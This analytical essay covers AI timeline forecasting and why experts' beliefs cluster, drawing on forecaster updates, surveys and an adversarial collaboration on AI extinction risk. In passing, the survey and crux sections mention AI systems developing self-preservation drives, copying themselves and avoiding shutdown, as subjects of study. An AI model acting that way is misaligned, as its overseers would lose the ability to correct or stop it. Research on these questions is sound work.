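When Kokotajlo lengthened his timeline in December 2025, he listed what would change his mind. He would move his date earlier if AI kept improving on benchmarks at the same pace, or if AI revenue grew at least fourfold in 2026. He would move it later if revenue only doubled. He thought the benchmark trends would more likely than not slow down. They didn't in the next few months, so he had good reason to choose an earlier date in April.

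But even before any of this happened, he also expected to shorten his timelines. He had private information that pointed towards shorter timelines and planned to take it into account in one to three months. On the usual theory of rational belief, he should have updated immediately, though he may have needed time to work out what the information meant.

One of the changes in April was not on his list. As Kokotajlo and colleagues report, the team estimates how long a task AI must be able to complete, with 80% reliability, before it can replace a company's programmers. Length here means the time a skilled person would need. Kokotajlo cut his median estimate of this requirement from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his new estimate that task length doubles every four months, a third of the requirement means

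log₂(3) × 4 ≈ 6.3

fewer months of waiting, if growth is steadily exponential. This would account for roughly a third of the change in his date for an automated coder.

Lakatos would not call this a rescue, because the theory wasn't in trouble. AI had been improving faster than the team expected. Still, the requirement was little more than a guess. In December, Kokotajlo had wondered whether AI might only need to complete month-long tasks or would need to complete tasks that take 100 years. Lowering the requirement to one year does lead to a new prediction, that AI able to complete year-long tasks will make human programmers unnecessary. But he also worried that METR would have largely stopped measuring task length by 2027, because long tasks are so expensive to build and test. If so, nobody will be able to check whether one year was right.

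In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues reduced their dependence on this guess by adding two other methods. One extrapolates revenue and the other extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI had doubled programmers' speed, that the amount above normal speed was doubling every five months, and that a speed-up of 20 times would correspond to an automated coder. The amount above normal speed has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

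log₂(19) × 5 ≈ 21 months

and gives a date in the spring of 2028. The methods agreed closely, and he became slightly more confident as a result.

That agreement is less impressive because one person supplied the inputs to every method. The team admits that its existing views may have subconsciously biased the choice of inputs. Its members tried not to look at the results first, but Lifland saw the output of a simple version of the programming model before he chose his inputs for the full one.

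The August update also estimates that events are moving at 70–90% of the speed in *AI 2027*. This figure is not comparable with February's 65%, because the team had removed old predictions from the calculation, including one about SWE-Bench Verified that AI had fallen far short of. A simple average over individual predictions would already have given 75% in February. Dropping old predictions may be reasonable for measuring the current pace, but readers who want to know how often the team has been right also need to see the misses.

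The largest miss in August was about public attention. *AI 2027* had expected many more Americans to regard AI as a leading problem. The team wondered whether it should have chosen a better measure, since AI seemed more prominent than a year before. One reader replied that the team was mostly hearing from people who already cared about AI, and that he trusted the survey more. Another argued that public awareness doesn't affect how fast AI improves, so the miss should not count against the timeline. Both seem right. The team misjudged the public's reaction, but that gives us little reason to doubt its date for an automated coder.

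The forecasts also became harder to refute in August, when the team began forecasting what will happen if AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. This is clearer than before, when the forecasters had different assumptions in mind. But if governments or companies slow development, a missed date will no longer show that the forecast was wrong.

The team then returned to 2027 because METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its old rate. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence because it could have helped competitors. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that forecasters should have moved months earlier, since the companies had already described how fast they were going. He thinks automated researchers in 2027 are possible but less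 likely than not. If he is right that little of the news was new, part of the jump in November was a late correction, and people who now treat 2027 as the expected date may have updated too far.

### What early benchmark results cost the long camp

If someone expects AGI late because she thinks AI will improve slowly at everything, a benchmark score that arrives years earlier than she expected is a failed prediction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores the predictions 421 people made in a survey about what AI would achieve by the end of 2025.

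| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

People who expected human-level AI by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. The later group's forecasts were slightly more accurate overall, but the difference was not statistically significant. The results therefore gave neither group much reason to adopt the other's timeline. They are also weak evidence about people with very long timelines, because half the respondents expected human-level AI by 2030 and 90% expected it by 2040.

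A forecaster can also expect rapid progress on benchmarks but a late AGI, if she thinks the tests measure little of what matters. Epoch AI describes this as a crucial difference between Lifland and Erdil. Because of it, most benchmark results don't undermine Erdil's late date. He had already argued in early 2025 that success in one area kept revealing weaknesses in others, so he didn't make up this view as an excuse after AI did well. His view does imply that AI should be slower to become useful than to pass tests, so the growth of revenue by a factor of about 4.8 in 2025 counts somewhat against him. A dated series of his forecasts, like Kokotajlo's, would show whether his other beliefs have changed since.

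Narayanan and Kapoor protect their thesis more strongly, because they don't count new AI models as evidence for or against it. They therefore need evidence from how quickly organisations change. If a large industry reorganised itself around AI within two or three years, that would be a real failure for their thesis, and it should also make them doubt their forecast of slow economic growth.

### Experts who expected too little

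The Forecasting Research Institute has concluded from recent benchmark results that the median expert on its panel is substantially underestimating progress. Todd reached a similar conclusion and says he too expected too little. He found that AI company leaders were the main group to expect too much, though only slightly. What they predicted would happen in six months typically took six to 18 months.

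The experts' error should bring their AGI dates forward somewhat, but by less if they also come to doubt the assumption that progress on tests carries over to ordinary jobs. We can't tell from the panel's published medians whether its members applied that reasoning consistently. The median date might move because one group of experts changed its mind, while the median forecast for economic growth stayed the same because a different group didn't. To find out whether connected beliefs move together, we would need each person's answers to both questions from before and after they learned of the error.

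### Two sceptics in 2026

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel accepts much of the short camp's economics. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), he was "moderately bearish in the short term, and explosively bullish in the long term", but he thought the short camp's beliefs conflicted with one another. AI companies were spending heavily to train models in particular skills, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. In his view, this training is pointless if AI will soon learn on the job as people do, and if it won't, AGI is probably not close.

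In a reply that same month, Kokotajlo agreed that learning on the job was one of AI's most plausible remaining weaknesses, but doubted that AI needed to overcome it before automating AI research. Companies might be able to update models regularly with what thousands of deployed copies had learned, and the automated researchers could then solve the problem properly. His claim is an auxiliary assumption in Duhem's sense, and it implies that research should speed up noticeably while models still learn poorly on the job. METR's estimate, if correct, is some evidence for it.

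After that estimate came out, Mowshowitz listed Patel among the people who had moved towards shorter timelines. Patel could shorten his timeline without changing his long-term view, since he already expected explosive effects once AI could learn properly. The change alone doesn't show whether he now accepts Kokotajlo's answer, thinks AI has become better at learning, or simply trusts METR.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, drew the opposite conclusion in November in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He accepts that many of the short camp's forecasts have been stunningly accurate, but argues that those forecasts rely on tests with clear right answers. He cites internal figures from OpenAI and Google, where AI completes much shorter real research tasks than METR's trend would suggest. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI could complete with 80% reliability grew far more slowly between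 June and October 2026 than in *AI 2027*.

His argument passes Lakatos's test better than a general complaint about benchmarks would, because it implies that the gap between tests and real work will keep growing, and the next set of company figures could show otherwise. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which hasn't released comparable figures, while METR's estimate covers only Anthropic, so both could be right about the companies they studied.

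## What would tell the explanations apart, and what do the data show?

A failed prediction can show whether one forecaster reasons consistently, if she has also published her other beliefs. To learn about a whole camp, researchers need many people's answers to many questions. Correlations among those answers aren't enough to tell the explanations apart, because Anna's premise and Ben's circle of friends produced the same correlations.

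### Three tests

One test is to check where the correlations among beliefs disappear. If a root belief produces the package, the other beliefs should be almost uncorrelated among people who agree about the root. If a group produces it, the correlations should instead vanish among members of the same group. A second test is to check whether the package includes beliefs that the root has no bearing on, such as those about the moral status of AI systems. A third is to follow a package over time and see whether it changes when the evidence changes or when alliances do.

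| What a researcher does | Result if a shared model produces the package | Result if loyalty produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Compares people who agree about the root belief | Their other beliefs are almost unrelated | Their other beliefs still go together |
| Compares people in the same camp | Their beliefs still go together, since members who doubt the root also doubt what follows from it | Their beliefs are almost unrelated |
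| Asks about something the root has no bearing on | The answers don't fit the package | The answers fit it, if the camp has a position |
| Follows the same people over time | Beliefs move after evidence about the root | Beliefs move after leaders or allies change sides |

The results in the last column would count against a shared model, but they wouldn't prove a motive. Dora, who sided with Emil on control because he agreed with her about AI research, would help produce the same results without wanting to please him. Clara is harder to place because her beliefs adjusted to one another, so no single cause links them. Among people like her, beliefs could remain somewhat correlated no matter what the researcher held fixed.

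### When a survey measures the root badly

Correlations can also remain because the survey measured the root premise poorly. Suppose half the population accepts Anna's premise, and everyone holds each of her six beliefs with probability 0.9 if they accept it and 0.1 if they don't. Any two of the six beliefs then have a correlation of 0.64, which falls to zero among people who really agree about the premise.

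But the researcher sees only their answers to a question about it. Suppose the question sorts people correctly 80% of the time. One in five of those who seem to accept the premise actually rejects it, along with most of the package. Within this group, the correlation between two beliefs is

(0.8 × 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.1)²) / (0.74 × 0.26) ≈ 0.53,

where 0.74 is the share of the group that holds any one of the beliefs.

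| People the question sorts correctly | Correlation left between two beliefs |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 95% | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.39 |
| 80% | 0.53 |
| 50% | 0.64 |

A researcher who found 0.53 might conclude that the premise explains very little, although in this population it explains everything.

The error can also make a group look responsible for the correlation when it isn't. Suppose 90% of the people who accept the premise join a group, 10% of those who reject it do too, and the group never changes anyone's mind. Membership is easy to record accurately. Holding membership fixed lowers the correlation to 0.39, while holding the survey answers fixed lowers it only to 0.53. The group then seems to be the better explanation, but only because membership is a better measure of who accepts the premise than the survey question is.

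Researchers can reduce the problem by asking about the root in several ways. If five questions each sort people correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors, the majority answer is correct about 94% of the time. That still leaves a correlation of about 0.28, so researchers should also estimate how noisy the questions are and correct for it.

Answers to questions about AI are likely to be noisy, because people understand the terms differently. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD about debates on the Lex Fridman podcast, sorts the disagreements between AI "doomers" and "boomers" by whether they rest on definitional, factual, causal or moral premises. If one person thinks "automating AI research" means writing the code and another thinks it means having the ideas, they can give opposite answers without disagreeing about what AI will do.

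### Finding the centre of a network

A researcher who doesn't know which belief is the root can look for it with belief-network analysis. Boutyline (2017), in *Theories and Methods for a Cognitive Macro-Sociology of Culture*, presents this method in a chapter written with his fellow sociologist Stephen Vaisey. Each belief is a point in a network, and the correlation r between two beliefs determines the length of the line between them:

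length = 1 / r².

Strongly correlated beliefs are therefore close together. Suppose A and B each have a correlation of 0.5 with a root, C, and are otherwise unrelated. If all the relationships are linear, the correlation between A and B is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The direct line from A to B is 16 long, but the route through C is 4 + 4 = 8. In a large network built this way, many of the shortest routes between distant beliefs pass through the root, so the belief that lies on the most shortest routes is the best candidate for the root.

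Boutyline and Vaisey applied the method to 40 political beliefs held by 1,543 people in the 2000 American National Election Study. They wanted to compare two theories. The linguist George Lakoff had proposed that people think of the nation as a family, so their views on raising children shape their politics. The rival theory was that people start by identifying as liberal or conservative and then learn from politicians and journalists what their side believes.

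Ideological identity was on 35% of the shortest routes. The next most central belief, about limited government, was on 12%, and the three questions about parenting were together on 7%. Ideological identity ranked first in all 1,000 random resamples of the respondents, and it remained the most central when the researchers randomly dropped 12 of the 40 beliefs. When they removed ideological identity, no other belief reliably took its place.

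This is strong evidence against parenting as the root of American political beliefs, but weaker evidence that identity produces the rest. Someone could work out her opinions one at a time and then call herself a liberal because most of them are liberal. A label that sums up people's beliefs could therefore also end up in the middle of the network, and a single survey can't show whether the label or the beliefs came first.

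The researchers then compared 44 groups within the population, such as women, people with high incomes and people who knew little about politics. The groups differed a lot in how strongly their beliefs were correlated, but hardly at all in which beliefs went together. For a typical pair of groups, 99.6% of the correlations that were significant in both had the same sign. If beliefs about AI follow the same pattern, specialists and casual readers will hold much the same packages, but the casual readers' beliefs will be less strongly correlated.

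A network of AGI beliefs would need to include questions about which camp people feel part of and about beliefs that could underlie the others, such as whether AI can automate AI research. If the camp turned out to be central, that would be some evidence that people form their beliefs as Ben does. If the belief about research were central, that would be evidence that they form them as Anna does, though she might still have got her premise from her friends.

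### AI as a tool or as an agent

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports correlations between experts' beliefs about AI. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) and said how well they knew various technical terms. The survey defined AGI as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists.

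Field found two clusters of beliefs. In the first, AI is seen as a controllable tool. People who thought future AI systems would have no goals of their own also tended to think that we can always turn off systems that behave badly, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. They were more likely to want AGI soon. In the second, AI is seen as an uncontrollable agent. People who expected advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation also tended to think technical researchers should worry about catastrophic risks.

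Some of these correlations hardly need an explanation. Anyone who thinks that AI will have no drives should doubt that it will develop a drive to preserve itself. Someone who thinks that people exaggerate catastrophic risks will be less keen for researchers to worry about them. In these cases, the two questions measure nearly the same belief, so the correlation between the answers doesn't show that people hold a package of beliefs.

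The averages for each profession say more about how far the package extends:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AI that behaves badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Some AI systems, now or in future, may have welfare that matters | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
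| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Safety researchers were more confident in existing methods and less willing to dismiss AGI as distant, which is roughly what we would expect from the short-timeline package. But people in industry were slightly less likely than safety researchers to call safety work a waste of time, the reverse of what we would expect if people simply defended their own profession.

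The question about AI welfare is a rough version of the test with irrelevant beliefs. None of the three possible roots discussed earlier implies anything about moral status, so a shared model shouldn't link it to the rest of the package. Field found that answers to this question correlated very little with other beliefs, as the shared-model explanation predicts. Loyalty would predict the same, though, if neither camp has a settled position on AI welfare. Morris does find the claim that AI is or may soon be conscious in some versions of Hype, but these are media narratives, and the choice of who gets to speak in the media can create a link that is missing among experts.

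Field describes support for AI welfare as similar across the professions. In the table, safety researchers' support is about a point higher, but the sample included only about ten of them, so some of the gap could be chance.

### Does unfamiliarity explain scepticism?

Many respondents didn't know the vocabulary of AI safety. About 63% had at most heard the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that an AI system with almost any goal would have reasons to preserve itself and gain resources. Among people who knew about scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

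Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. That is possible, but familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of only −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. The cause could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. Familiarity may also partly measure membership in a group of safety researchers, because people who join one learn its vocabulary along with its conclusions.

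Field's survey included a small experiment that could help tell the explanations apart. It randomly assigned each participant one of four short readings. Three warned about advanced technology, including extracts from the computer scientist Stuart Russell and from Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention AGI or extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not enough to rule out chance. Field takes this as a sign that participants' worldviews are robust. But only 87 people were left by that stage, or about 22 per reading, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Five minutes of reading also gives people much less knowledge than studying the subject would.

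The sample has other weaknesses. Only about 10% of the people Field emailed replied, and those with strong views may have been more likely to reply. Most of the safety researchers came from a single Cambridge fellowship that also funded the survey, so they may share teachers, friends and reading lists as well as a profession.

Field also didn't ask people when they expected AGI. Field uses "timelines" to mean people's views on when we should build it, and two people who both expect AGI in 2030 can disagree completely about that. Field also didn't recalculate the correlations with a root belief or a group held fixed. The survey is good evidence that experts' beliefs about AI's controllability cluster, but not good evidence about why they do.

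### Twenty-two people try to find their cruxes

In a 2022 forecasting tournament, specialists and superforecasters estimated threats to humanity. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion barely moved either group, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. In a more intensive follow-up study, researchers asked people on both sides to work out why they disagreed.

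The follow-up study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, recruited 22 people for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to agree on what evidence would change their minds. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists who had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists familiar with AI. The search for them began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funded the study.

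They worked together for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other group to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes. The participants also debated online and estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers.

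| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001–2% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% | 2.4–55% |

Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six said their main reason was that governments and the public had started to take AI risk more seriously after GPT-4's release. So even this small change was partly a response to the news rather than to the sceptics' arguments.

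Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the stalemate, since both sides could summarise each other's arguments well. They also largely agreed on whether powerful AI would arrive this century. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%.

They disagreed about what would happen next. The concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The groups gave similar probabilities, with medians of 40% and 30%, of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years. A sceptic in this study could therefore accept a fairly early date for AGI and still think disaster was centuries away.

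### Why the best crux closed so little of the gap

The participants and researchers thought of about 250 possible cruxes, mostly events that might happen by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. For the pair of opponents whose disagreement this question would reduce by a typical amount, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, or by about 5%.

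The answer could still change people's estimates considerably. Suppose two people agree that an event has a 50% chance of happening. One would put the risk of catastrophe at 40% if it happened and 10% if it didn't, so she now says 25%. The other would say 5% if it happened and 1% if it didn't, so he now says 3%. The gap between them is 22 points. It would widen to 35 if the event happened and shrink to 9 if it didn't, which still averages 22. An event can be expected to narrow such a gap only if the two people disagree about how likely it is.

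The 5% figure is therefore small partly because the groups had similar short-term expectations, so it is not a measure of stubbornness. In the earlier tournament too, specialists and superforecasters often agreed about the near future of AI while disagreeing about extinction.

The most useful questions also differed between the groups. Concerned participants wanted to know about progress in alignment research, while sceptics wanted to know about lethal technologies and real cases of AI seeking power. Many measures of AI's abilities and near-term economic effects were not strong cruxes for either group, although such measures greatly affect forecasts of when AGI will arrive. This supports the earlier judgement that AGI's arrival date is only weakly linked to how dangerous AI is.

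One of the more informative questions for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. People might find this question informative because they defer to their camp, or because they think their peers would change their minds only after learning something important. Rosenberg and colleagues think the second reason is more likely, but they don't claim to have separated the two.

### A difference in worldview, or only about AI?

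Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the disagreement was often connected to broader differences in worldview. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often driven less intelligent ones to extinction, and they were more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps.

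These starting points could be root beliefs. If change is usually slow, we should expect slow takeoff, slow adoption and plenty of time to correct mistakes. But one reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected that a worldview ought to apply to more than one subject. If the concerned participants trust long theoretical arguments only when the subject is AI, they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to. Another reader suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory, so the concerned participants might have used theoretical arguments because their position required them, not because they generally prefer them.

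Researchers could also look for correlations outside the package by asking both groups to judge long arguments about pensions or epidemics, where neither has a side to defend. The Institute says it would like to know whether the difference would persist in other debates. Until someone checks, "worldview" may describe only the disagreement about AI, rather than a broader difference that explains it.

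In the 2022 tournament, specialists gave higher probabilities than superforecasters to all the extinction risks, including nuclear weapons and biological threats, though the difference was much larger for AI. Beliefs about AI research can't easily explain the specialists' higher estimates for nuclear war. A general belief that civilisation is fragile could explain them, but so could temperament, or the tendency of people who fear catastrophes to specialise in them. So the specialists' answers probably don't depend only on a model of AI progress.

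### Why a stalemate fits both explanations

Honest people with very different root beliefs would often still disagree after two months of trying to persuade each other, so such a stalemate does not show that people are protecting a package. Suppose one person is 90% sure of a root belief and another is 10% sure, and after discussing it both accept that what they have learned favours the belief by 1.5 to 1. If both update correctly, the first becomes about 93% sure and the second about 14%, which narrows the gap between them only from 80 points to 79.

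If a stalemate is 80% likely when two honest people have different roots, and 90% likely when they are protecting packages, seeing one raises the probability of protection from 50% to only

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 53%.

A better test is to record in advance how far each person expects an event to move her forecast, then check whether it does. Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of a concerned participant who starts at 25% and names an event with a 20% chance of happening. She says she would fall to 6.2% if it happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. If the event happens and she stays at 25%, she will have to explain what else changed. Participants in the study made many such forecasts, which are listed with each person's camp in *adversarial-collab*, the Forecasting Research Institute's public package of data and code. Most of the questions will have answers by 2030, when someone could ask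 the same people again.

However, the study doesn't allow the screening-off test. The researchers chose the two groups for their opposite views on extinction, so comparing people within a group already removes most of the disagreement. With only 11 people in each group, a correlation would need to exceed about 0.6 to be statistically significant. The Forecasting Research Institute also says it doesn't know how strongly the answers to the cruxes depend on one another, and a test for a single root would require that information.

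### Evidence or alliances?

Neither Field nor Rosenberg and colleagues studied people for long enough to see whether a package follows evidence or alliances. Political scientists have more variation to study, because parties in different countries combine issues differently and sometimes change sides. Keskintürk (2022), in *The organization of political belief networks*, used surveys from many countries between 2017 and 2020 to examine whether the structure of people's beliefs depends on the structure of their country's politics. Keskintürk describes the results as consistent with theories of social constraint, in which people learn from political leaders which beliefs go together. *The Nature of Belief Networks in Mass Publics*, a 2026 conference paper, follows American belief networks from 1992 to 2016 and reports that they changed in some ways but not others.

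Evidence and alliances are harder to tell apart in AI, because a leader's change of mind is often both. When Amodei called for slower progress in September 2026, people who trusted him could reasonably have inferred that he had seen something worrying inside his company. Those who then became more favourable to a slowdown may have been treating his statement as evidence if they also raised their estimates of the danger, but were more likely following him if they changed only their view of the policy. Researchers would need the same people's answers from before and after September to find out. A standing panel like the Forecasting Research Institute's is well placed to collect them if it asks about policy and danger as well as dates.

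An experiment could separate the two explanations more clearly. Researchers could give AI specialists a proposal on a subject where neither camp has a known position, such as how companies should store old models, and tell each specialist, at random, that either Kokotajlo or Narayanan supports it. This is Cohen's design with camps in place of parties. The researchers could also give some of the specialists detailed evidence about the proposal. Specialists who treated the endorsement only as information about the proposal should rely on it less once they had that evidence.
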